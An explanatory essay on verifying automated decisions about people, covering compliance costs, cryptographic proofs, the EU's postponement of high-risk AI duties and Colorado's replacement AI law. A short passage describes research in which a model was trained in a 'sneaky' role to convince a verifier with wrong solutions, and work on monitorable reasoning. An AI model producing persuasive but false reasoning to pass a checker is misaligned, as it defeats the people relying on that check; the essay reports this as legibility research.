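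When applicants can easily fake what a lender checks, honest applicants can end up worse off. Suppose a lender must publish its rule, which is to approve anyone with $2,000 in savings. Some applicants borrow the money from relatives for a day. The lender raises the bar to $3,000, and a reliable customer with $2,500 must now borrow from relatives too or go without the loan. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) shows mathematically how a lender's defences against gaming make approval harder to get for people who deserved it anyway. The harm in this example comes from publishing the rule. Keeping logs or giving an auditor access wouldn't cause it, and a letter about one applicant's file reveals much less than the rule.

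Requiring firms to explain their AI's decisions can harm customers even if nobody cheats. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two competing firms whose customers differ in what they want from a product and its explanation. If the firms can choose whether to explain, they can cater to different customers and avoid a price war. Requiring them to explain everything removes that choice and, under some conditions, leaves both firms and customers worse off, though mandatory explanations often benefit society in the model. The model assumes explanations cost nothing to produce and leaves out gaming, so any harm comes from competition alone. The result therefore has little bearing on the cook, who can't take the claim to a second council.

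### Language models that show their working

Training a language model to give correct answers doesn't make its written reasoning easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems. The model became more accurate, but people with limited time struggled to judge its solutions.

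The team then trained the model together with a smaller one, the verifier, which had to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The larger model earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions. However, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that accuracy reached only 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained purely to be correct. Researchers call this gap the legibility tax.

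Kim and Lee use two models to almost eliminate the accuracy lost by making solutions checkable. One model solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a checkable form while keeping the answer. The solver alone got 57.0% of the problems right, and the pair got 56.9%. A single model trained roughly as in earlier work got 22.3%. The models were small and old, and nobody tested the rewritten solutions on people.

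A rewritten solution lets a reader check the answer but doesn't show how the solver reached it. That is fine in maths, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, but it is a problem for decisions about people. As Brandes explained, American courts don't let an agency supply a new reason for a decision after making it, and a second model that writes the best available case for a refusal may be doing that.

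Legible reasoning also takes computing time, because a model generates text piece by piece. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly. On difficult science questions, another model's rating of the reasoning's completeness and readability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss. However, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that wordy reasoning tires human readers and hampers weaker models that check it.

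### Estimates of the compliance bill

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Verification would cost the provider another €3,000 to €7,500, and human oversight would cost the deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year. Together, these costs come to €14,000 to €22,500 in the first year, or 8% to 13% of the system's value.

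The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, published a very different estimate that year. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* put the cost at up to €400,000 for a smaller firm with one high-risk system. Much of the gap comes from the quality management system, a firm's written procedures for design, testing and records. A study for the Commission had put the cost of building one from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000. Researchers who worked on that study objected that many firms already have one. Both estimates predate the final text of the Act, and neither subtracts the value of preventing errors through checking.

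The cost per decision depends as much on the number of decisions as on the total cost. A total of €22,500 comes to about 23 cents per decision for a deployer that makes 100,000 decisions a year, but €45 for one that makes 500. At €400,000, the figures are €4 and €800. A large bank could afford even the higher estimate, while a small lender might stop using the software.

California's privacy agency estimated the cost of its rules on automated decisions, which Colorado did not do for its AI Act. Early drafts covered software that helped a person decide, as well as profiling for targeted advertising. In 2025 the agency dropped the advertising provisions and limited the rules to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Its estimate of first-year costs fell from $834 million to $143 million, and it expected about 90% of the businesses originally covered to fall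 outside the rules. Most of the saving therefore came from exempting firms, and checking a decision became no cheaper. The benefits the agency counted were mainly reduced losses from cybercrime, which have little to do with whether an automated decision is right.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a much larger Californian figure of $55 billion, but that was the state's estimate of the initial cost of complying with its earlier general privacy act.

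Independent estimates for California are shaky. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, relies on estimates from three chatbots told to act as compliance officers. The state had allowed 120 hours for a firm's risk assessment in the first year. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours and ChatGPT 90 to 250, so the estimates differed from each other as much as from the state's figure. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* uses a similar method for a separate bill, AB 1018, and estimates a cost of $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. Its estimate for the whole economy ranges from billions to low trillions of dollars, which is too wide to guide a vote.

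These budgets don't show the shortage of people qualified to do the checking. In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) discussed the checklists governments use when buying AI with officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They concluded that the technical questions need an AI expert and that governments have too few. A Harvard laboratory looked for ways to satisfy a checklist while defeating its purpose, and found that a vendor could claim its model was too complex to explain, which an untrained buyer might accept. An agency that saves money by having a generalist fill in the form may therefore get a worthless check.

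Delays can also grow over the years. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 report that found America's environmental impact statements took 1,675 days on average, more than four and a half years. California's 120 hours is three weeks' work for one person. A software assessment is a much smaller job than a study of a dam or a motorway, but the delays in environmental reviews are a reason to put a deadline in the law.

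### Proving which model ran

Checking is harder when a supplier keeps its model secret. As the researchers behind *accountable algorithms* pointed out, cryptography offers a partial way round this. The usual tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which would work roughly like this for the cook's score of 81:

1. Before any claims arrive, the council publishes a commitment, a short string of characters computed from all the numbers in the model and a random secret. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the model, or find a different model that fits the same string.
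2. Engineers rewrite the model as a long list of additions and multiplications. Each becomes an equation, such as *a* × *b* = *c*, that links one step of the calculation to the next.
3. The council runs the cook's claim and records every intermediate value. Software encodes these values in polynomials, constructed so that one identity between polynomials holds only if every equation on the list holds.
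4. The checker tests that identity at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the point comes from a set of about 10³⁸, a false calculation has a chance of roughly 1 in 10³² of passing. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials hide the model's values.

Checking a proof is quick, but producing one is slow. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, which takes about a second without a proof. The proof was less than 200 kilobytes. In 2025 another system, zkGPT, proved a run of the much smaller GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. Newer systems are probably faster. Even at these speeds, proving every reply of a busy chatbot would be impractical, but a model that scores benefit claims is so much smaller that a proof would hardly delay the decision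 letter.

A cryptographic proof wouldn't have helped the cook, because the council's model really did produce 81 from the two wages. The proof would have been valid even though the decision was wrong. It does protect against a switch of models. If an auditor has tested the committed model, the proof assures everyone that the council used that model. An auditor whom both sides trust could get much the same assurance by rerunning claims from the log, with one extra run per claim. The cryptography is therefore worth its overhead mainly where the supplier won't show its model even to an auditor or a court.

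### If AI does the paperwork

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to make much of this compliance work cheap. AI agents could run tests, compile reports, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. They therefore propose an "automatability trigger", under which a legislature enacts a duty now but the duty takes effect only when software can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price.

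One sample clause is written for an imagined law against the unauthorised export of AI models that could help someone engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that a suitable tool exists for determining whether a model falls under it. The tool must have false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%, be available to every firm for at most $10,000 per model, and produce an easy-to-read summary. Existing laws often exempt small firms, whereas this clause would cap the cost for all firms.

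The harm may occur before the tool is available, as O'Keefe and Frazier concede, and for benefit claims it already has. They also accept that software can't shorten a fixed waiting period or replace work that inherently needs a person. Human review is such work, so a trigger that depends on software being able to do it might never be met. The proposal suits logs, test reports and filings much better. Even for these, someone independent has to choose the tool, because a vendor whose model makes the decision, writes the log and certifies the result is checking its own work.

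Most of these savings are still to come. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter article on the same proposal, acknowledges that compliance costs still matter for now. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) proposes design goals and benchmarks for software that would keep an AI system within the law as data and legislation change, which suggests that the field is young.

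Checking some properties of computer code has become much cheaper. "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Such proofs used to take experts years, and seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years to verify. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because the older proof covers everything seL4 is supposed to do, while Claude proved selected security properties. Even so, a council's supplier could now consider proofs that would have been unaffordable a few years ago.

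A proof of this kind needs a precise statement about the code, for example that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. The supplier could prove that its software adds up wages correctly, logs every refusal and never reads the nationality field. These proofs wouldn't settle whether the cook's second payment in May was undeclared income, because the evidence for that is in the employer's payroll, not the code. A model that never reads the nationality field can still treat foreigners worse if it uses their surnames or postcodes.

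## The European Union postpones its rules for high-risk AI

Under the original AI Act, a council in the EU that introduced a benefit-scoring model today, in December 2026, would have needed one that its supplier had tested, documented and registered. Those duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The main justification for the delay was that Europe was not ready to apply the duties. But the European Commission had also promised to make the EU more competitive, and companies and the American government had been pressing for lighter rules.

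### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is stand-alone systems that qualify because of their use in areas such as education, hiring, credit, welfare, policing and migration. The second is AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts.

The provider must do most of the work before the first sale. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, the provider must test the system against measures and thresholds it set in advance. It must also write technical documentation that lets an authority judge whether the system complies. The instructions must give the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that reduce it. For example, a supplier that knew its model was less accurate for people paid every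 four weeks would have to tell the council.

The system must record events automatically for as long as it is in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the Act lists what the log must contain, including the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For a benefit score, the Act only requires the log to record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system. A log could meet that standard without showing how the system arrived at the cook's score of 81.

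The provider and the deployer share responsibility for human oversight. The provider has to design the system so that an overseer can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override a result and stop the system. The deployer has to supply suitable overseers. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or prepare decisions about them.

Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. Providers of welfare, hiring and credit systems carry out this assessment themselves. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, are involved mainly in certain biometric systems and products. An authority can use the documentation to check a benefit-scoring model, but no independent body has to check it before the council starts using it.

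The provider then registers the system in an EU database. Public authorities also register their use of it, and may not use a high-risk system that is not in the database. Most entries are public, except those for policing and migration.

Public bodies must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The same applies to private firms that provide public services, and to users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect and harm, who will oversee it, and what happens when something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They send the results to the national supervisory authority. Public bodies also enter a summary in the database, according to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*.

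### From proposal to law

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) appeared on 19 November 2025. It proposed that the duties for stand-alone systems start six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other aids were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. This resembles the trigger O'Keefe and Frazier propose.

Parliament and the governments in the Council dropped the trigger and turned the latest dates into fixed ones. The start date for stand-alone systems moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For systems built into products, it moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. Companies can plan more easily for a fixed date, but the duties can't start sooner even if the standards are ready early.

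Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The abstentions don't all signal a wish for stricter rules. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the right-wing Patriots for Europe group refused to support the compromise, and that the French liberals and Socialists largely abstained. The Council adopted the law on 29 June. It came into force on 27 July, three days after publication, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes as the very last minute.

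All the main duties remain, though some became lighter. Companies with fewer than 750 employees that also stay under a financial limit may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Deployers may complete parts of the rights assessment by referring to the assessment they already do under data protection law. AI in machinery leaves the Act's high-risk regime almost entirely, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

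Other changes make checking easier. If a company turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for assessing benefit claims, the chatbot's provider must now hand over technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The 2024 text only required cooperation in general terms. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also adds fines for providers that refuse. The AI Office, a regulator within the Commission, may now enter the premises of companies it supervises and order them to explain their systems.

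### A welfare model first used in November 2027

Suppose a city's welfare office starts using a new fraud-scoring model on 15 November 2027. Under the original timetable, the model would have had to comply from its first day. The amended Act moves the cut-off to 17 days after that date and exempts systems already in use by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

The exemption ends for public authorities on 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The Omnibus kept that date from the 2024 Act but extended the exemption to another 16 months' worth of new systems. If the city scores 2,000 claims a month, it will score about 65,000 before the high-risk duties apply to it.

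The table shows when the duties apply to a model whose design stays the same.

| First use of the model in the EU | Public authority, original timetable | Public authority, amended Act | Private firm, amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | By 2 August 2030 | By 2 August 2030 | Not at all |
| November 2027 | From first use | By 2 August 2030 | Not at all |
| January 2028 | From first use | From first use | From first use |

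The deadline depends on when someone first sold or used that type and model anywhere in the EU. A second city could buy the same unchanged model in 2029 and also wait until August 2030 to comply. A supplier whose model would otherwise be ready in early 2028 therefore has a good reason to finish it sooner and sell one copy before 2 December 2027.

Private firms can stay exempt indefinitely only if they leave the design unchanged, but a lender that never updated its credit model would soon be making bad loans. It is unclear how much updating ends the exemption. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) refers to systems that are "substantially modified". The Act defines a substantial modification partly by whether the provider foresaw the change in its first conformity assessment. An exempt model never had that assessment, so lenders and regulators may well disagree about whether routine retraining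 ends the exemption.

The exemption probably also delays the right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI. The Omnibus left the starting date for that right at 2 August 2026, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act. Someone wrongly flagged by the city's model in 2028 would have to rely on national administrative law or on data protection law, the basis of the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In a separate bill, the Commission has also proposed changing the data protection rule on automated decisions.

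### The fight over registration

The Commission wanted to completely abolish the duty to register systems that providers have judged not to be high-risk. A provider may decide this about a system used in a listed area, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people can't qualify, so a fraud score should remain high-risk. But because providers make this judgement themselves, the 2024 Act required them to register these systems anyway, so that others could see and question the judgement.

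EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, a statement by a network of European digital rights groups, calls the plan to end this registration one of the Commission's worst proposals. The plan would have let companies avoid the main duties "with almost no public trace". Parliament and the Council kept the registration but shortened the entry. They deleted the short summary of the grounds for the provider's judgement and the countries where the system was available, both of which were in the original list reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*. The entry still names the provider, the system, its purpose, its status and the legal condition the provider relies on.

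Suppose a supplier sells software that checks whether benefit applications are complete, and registers it as performing a narrow procedural task. An advice centre in Rotterdam can find the entry, but it can't see why the supplier thinks the software qualifies, or whether any Dutch authority could be using it. National authorities, however, can ask for the full assessment that the supplier must still write before selling the system.

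The legislators said the shorter entry would reduce costs, while calling registration "crucial" for public accountability. The saving must be small, since a provider that has already written the assessment can summarise it in a few sentences. A company would be very unlikely to leave Europe over so little work. The Commission nevertheless tried to remove the whole duty to register, which suggests that efforts to cut burdens can extend to requirements whose cost could hardly affect competition.

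### Unfinished standards

The preamble to the Omnibus attributes the new dates mainly to delays in preparing technical standards, setting up national authorities and arranging outside assessment. According to the preamble, keeping the original date without these in place would have risked a significant increase in costs.

Standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a number. European standards bodies are supposed to turn such phrases into procedures, and the law presumes that a company that follows these procedures complies. Without standards, a supplier has to decide for itself what is appropriate, and may later face a regulator who disagrees.

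The evidence for this explanation is good. In *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, Armangau quotes Hanane Taidi, head of a trade association for companies that assess compliance, as saying that many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Outside assessors can't be appointed until those authorities exist. Taidi's members earn money from such assessments, so they had little reason to invent an excuse for delay. The Commission was late too. The Act gave it until February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk, but in July it still had only new drafts, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that many already considered the original date unrealistic when the Commission proposed the delay.

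Still, the explanation fits some systems better than others. A shortage of outside assessors could hold up a medical device, but not a welfare or hiring model that the provider assesses itself. The Commission could have written "common specifications", which serve the same purpose as standards and which the Act allows if the standards bodies miss their deadline. Writing them would also have taken time, so some delay may have been unavoidable, but the legislators could have tried a shorter one.

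Late standards also can't explain the permanent changes, which remove machinery from the high-risk regime and delete two items from a database entry.

### Draghi, industry and Washington

Those permanent changes fit a wider programme to make the EU more competitive. The memorandum accompanying the European Commission's proposal begins with the Commission's commitment to policies that strengthen competitiveness and "lighten the regulatory burdens on people, businesses and administrations". The AI bill was one of a series of such packages, which began in February 2025 after EU leaders called for simpler legislation.

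The programme owed much to *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote at the Commission's request. Draghi argued that Europe was falling behind the United States mainly in technology. He blamed a fragmented market, a lack of capital for growing companies, and regulation, counting around 100 EU laws focused on technology. In September 2025 he went further and recommended pausing the AI Act's high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood. The Commission proposed its delay two months later.

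In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, published an open letter calling for a two-year pause on the Act's main duties. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, but the Commission proposed a pause four months later.

That reversal is the best evidence that pressure mattered, but it isn't conclusive. The governments' deadline for naming authorities fell in August, between the refusal and the proposal, and it became clearer over the autumn that the standards would not be ready in time. The two explanations also overlap. When Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025, his argument was about missing standards as well as competitiveness.

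The largest technology companies also did not get everything they wanted. Armangau reports that the lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the proposed delay but wanted "bolder" action. It asked the EU to raise the computing-power threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", and to change how copyright rules apply abroad. The final law does neither. European manufacturers and banks also build or use high-risk systems, and some had publicly asked for relief. The consumer organisation BEUC overlooked them when it described the proposal as deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech".

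American pressure is also well documented. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In August President Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies. Shortly before the Commission published its proposal, the *Financial Times* quoted an unnamed senior EU official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the AI Act.

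However, the Omnibus doesn't match what the US government seemed to want most. American complaints focused on rules for online platforms, digital taxes and the Act's duties for general-purpose models, most of which come from American laboratories. The duties for those models had applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus didn't suspend them. It postponed duties for hiring, credit and welfare systems, which many European companies and public bodies build or use. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act, but there is little sign that it determined which parts changed.

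The postponement was therefore mainly due to poor preparation, which made the original date hard for even the Act's supporters to defend. Concern about competitiveness better explains the permanent cuts, and probably also why the Commission reopened the law instead of supplying the missing guidance faster.

### No full impact assessment

EDRi objects that the process relied on weak evidence, included too little consultation of public-interest groups and had "no proper impact assessment". The Commission normally does such an assessment for important proposals, comparing several options and estimating what each would cost and whom it would affect. Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird, quoted by Armangau, also said the omnibus procedure bypasses the usual assessments.

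The Commission answered that the amendments were targeted and technical, so there were no real alternatives to compare. It published a staff working document with the proposal instead.

That answer is reasonable for small corrections, such as aligning the Act with aviation law, but weak for the delay, which had obvious alternatives. The Commission could have compared a 16-month delay with an eight-month one, or postponed only the duties that depend on standards. A council doesn't need a European technical standard to tell people that it uses a scoring model, or to write down whom the model might harm. An assessment might still have supported the full delay, because the council's supplier has to provide some of the information. But the Commission would have had to weigh the money saved against the errors that people would suffer in the meantime.

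EDRi also worries about the precedent. A company that expects the EU to reopen a law before it applies has less reason to prepare and more reason to lobby. Companies that prepared on time have paid for compliance that their competitors could put off. EDRi fears that the EU's change of direction will reinforce a race to the bottom in digital rules around the world, though other governments had their own reasons for weakening their rules.

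### Did anyone leave?

The preamble to the Omnibus discusses compliance costs at length but doesn't mention any company that left the EU, or any investment that went elsewhere, because of the high-risk duties. There is no public evidence of such a move. Since the duties never took effect, nobody could compare companies before and after. At most, companies might have stayed away because they expected the duties to apply.

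Draghi reports that close to 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of over $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States. The AI Act can't have caused many of these moves, because the Commission only proposed it in April 2021. The figure is better evidence for Draghi's other explanations, such as the shortage of capital for growing companies.

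In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new model in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and Apple postponed several AI features there. Meta's dispute was mainly about using personal data for training, and Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Neither case concerned a requirement that decisions about people be checkable, but both show that European users can lose access to a product even if no company relocates.

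Researchers could look for signs in funding data that the Act deterred investment, even though, as a defender of the delay could point out, they can't observe a single project that never happened. If the Act did deter investment, funding for European hiring and credit software should have fallen relative to funding for European AI outside the high-risk areas, and the same gap should not have opened in the United States.

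The postponement saves a deployer roughly €7,000 to €11,000 per system over 16 months, based on the Commission's 2021 estimate of what human oversight costs. A supplier that launches before the cut-off can save much more, because its model may never need a conformity assessment if it stays unchanged. The postponement harms people whom such systems wrongly refuse or flag, and who will find it harder to learn why. In Armangau's report, Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch warned of biased models refusing loans without the customer's knowledge. The warning overstates the risk to borrowers, many of whom can still demand an explanation under data protection law. It applies better to cases where an official formally makes the decision on a model's advice.

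On 2 December 2026, the Omnibus's new bans on AI that produces child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent began to apply. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems are due to apply from 2 December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale. If it uses all that time, providers would have three months to use the guidance before the duties apply. If the standards are late again, the Commission can't move the date on its own, and Parliament and the Council would have to pass another law.

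## Colorado repeals its AI Act before it takes effect

Colorado repealed its AI Act in May 2026, less than seven weeks before it was due to start, and replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. This went further than the EU, which kept most of its duties for high-risk AI and moved the dates. Competition seems to have helped weaken Colorado's verifiability requirement, since state officials had worried openly that the first law would drive business away. The federal government was also attacking the law at the time, and many firms thought it too hard to comply with.

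### Two years of doubts

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024. It was the first comprehensive US state law on AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It mainly aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how software treats or affects groups defined by race, sex, disability and similar characteristics. Polis, a former internet entrepreneur, signed it "with reservations". In his signing letter, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and a patchwork of state rules that could hold back innovation, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024).

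The sponsor of Colorado's bill, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had worked with Connecticut senator James Maroney on identical bills that other states could copy. As Colorado's bill approached its final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, announced that he would veto Maroney's. Polis's administration wanted Rodriguez to accept a task force instead, but he kept pursuing the bill. Ruthie Barko of the industry group TechNet warned that Colorado could become an island of regulation.

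Within a month of the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly announced that they wanted to revise the law. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser, three members of Congress and Denver's mayor asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027, to allow time for a solution that would not stifle innovation or drive business out of the state. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes these letters to show that the state's leaders disliked the law. Weiser's position shifted the most. In 2024 his office testified that the bill might contain too few safeguards, but by August 2025 he was calling it "really problematic". That month the legislature moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 but did not change the law's duties.

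### A lawsuit and an agreed halt

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser on 9 April 2026. It said that Grok counted as high-risk under the law because employers can use it to screen CVs and mortgage brokers can use it to process applications. The law would therefore force the company to change Grok's answers to fit the state's views on race, in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. xAI also objected that the law regulated conduct outside Colorado and left essential terms vague.

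The United States joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the Trump administration's first step in court to limit the states' power to regulate AI. An executive order of December 2025 had already criticised Colorado's law by name and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*).

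The federal complaint argued that the law itself caused discrimination, because deployers who must watch for differences between groups and correct them will adjust their systems by race and sex. No court has yet ruled on this argument, but one that accepted it could make it hard for any state to require firms to break down a model's errors by group. Deployers can correct some differences without adjusting by race or sex, however. A lender that finds more errors among one group's applications can repair the faulty data that causes them without setting a different threshold for that group.

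Enforcement stopped on 27 April, when a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser to halt it, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. So no judge found the law likely to be unconstitutional. Weiser wanted the legislature to change the law and chose not to defend it for the time being.

The order bars Weiser from investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days of the adoption of final rules. The order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same legislative session, and its wording isn't limited to xAI. If Colorado adopts its rules on 20 December 2026, xAI files on 17 January, and the court rules on 1 April, Weiser's office could not act on violations up to 15 April. Every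 company would then have three and a half months under the new law without risking a state penalty. xAI had not filed a request by mid-November.

### The two laws, duty by duty

Rodriguez also sponsored the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. He introduced it on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Negotiations had started long before the bill was introduced. Polis set up a working group soon after the 2024 act passed, and the group's proposal contained features of the final law, such as a single combined notice for credit decisions, as Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* shows.

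The table compares the main duties.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No, but existing anti-discrimination law still applies |
| Run a risk-management programme | Yes | No |
| Write an impact assessment | Every year | No |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Give deployers documentation | Yes, including how the developer tested for discrimination | Yes, on intended uses, training data, known limits and instructions |
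| Keep records | Three years | Three years |
| Tell people that software is in use | Yes | Yes, but a posted notice or link is enough |
| Explain an adverse result | Main reasons, the system's role and the data used | The decision and the software's role within 30 days, with data details on request |
| Let people correct wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

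Suppose the part-time cook lived in Denver, and a landlord's screening software counted two wages in one month, classified the cook's income as unstable and rejected the rental application. Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the landlord must describe in plain language, within 30 days, the decision and the software's part in it. The cook can then ask for the software's name and version and the types and sources of data it used, correct a factual error, and request a review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to reverse the decision, must consider the original evidence, and may not simply defer to the software.

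Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe this right to human review as new, but the 2024 act already offered an appeal. The limit on that right has changed. The old wording would have required a review that was easy for a person to do but expensive. The new wording may not, which gives landlords a reason to refuse one. The definition of a proper review has also become stricter.

A benefit claim might get less protection under the new act than under the 2024 act. The new act covers decisions about public benefits, but it excludes activities relating to technology used for fraud prevention. The 2024 act excluded anti-fraud software only where it was not a substantial factor in the decision. A county that used a score to pick out suspicious claims could now argue that none of the duties apply. The exclusion also mentions controls "required under state or federal law", and a court might read those words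 as limiting it to checks required by law. The cook would have to persuade a court to accept that narrower reading before getting an explanation of the score.

The new act largely exempts hospitals and health insurers covered by federal privacy law. Other insurers comply by following Colorado's existing insurance rules, and lenders can use the refusal notices that federal law already requires if these also contain what Colorado requires. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the 2024 act lacked such accommodations or left them underdeveloped. The new act also exempts a general consumer chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for important decisions and its terms forbid that use. xAI could probably keep much of its business outside the law by forbidding that use in Grok's terms.

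The new law is tougher in two respects. The 2024 act exempted most deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its heaviest duties, but the 2026 act applies to firms of any size. It also voids contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination, so a software company can't require a landlord to cover the damages if the company's product discriminates.

### Fewer checks before anyone complains

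Most of the surviving provisions help people who have already received a bad result. The state and the public lost more than those people did. Under the 2024 act, the attorney general could have demanded a firm's impact assessments, and firms would have had to report any discrimination they discovered in their systems to the attorney general. Firms would also have had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems and how they managed the risks. Under the new law, the public can learn from a notice that a landlord uses screening software, but not how well the software works.

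The attorney general can still investigate and ask for records, including the software's version and change history. However, the office needs a reason to investigate, and until 2030 it must give most firms 60 days to fix a violation before it sues. The legislature granted $46,190 for this work in the current year, assuming it would take two fifths of a full-time employee. Neither law lets individuals sue under its own provisions, so only the attorney general can enforce them. From January 2028, the office must report each year how many cases it has brought and how many firms it has given time to fix a violation.

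The most serious loss is that no one has to review many decisions together anymore. A yearly impact assessment might have revealed that the landlord's software misreads four-weekly pay. Now each rejected tenant has to notice the error and complain. The assessment might still have missed the pattern, because the 2024 act focused on discrimination and being paid every four weeks is not a protected characteristic.

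### The fight over the rules

The new law requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by 1 January 2027. The duties start that day whether or not the rules are ready. Weiser's department filed a first draft on 11 August, issued a revised one on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) would restore some of what the legislature removed. The statute requires a description of the decision and the software's role in it, but not the main reasons for a refusal. The draft rules would require those reasons too, so the cook would learn not only that software helped reject the application but also that it did so because of unstable income.

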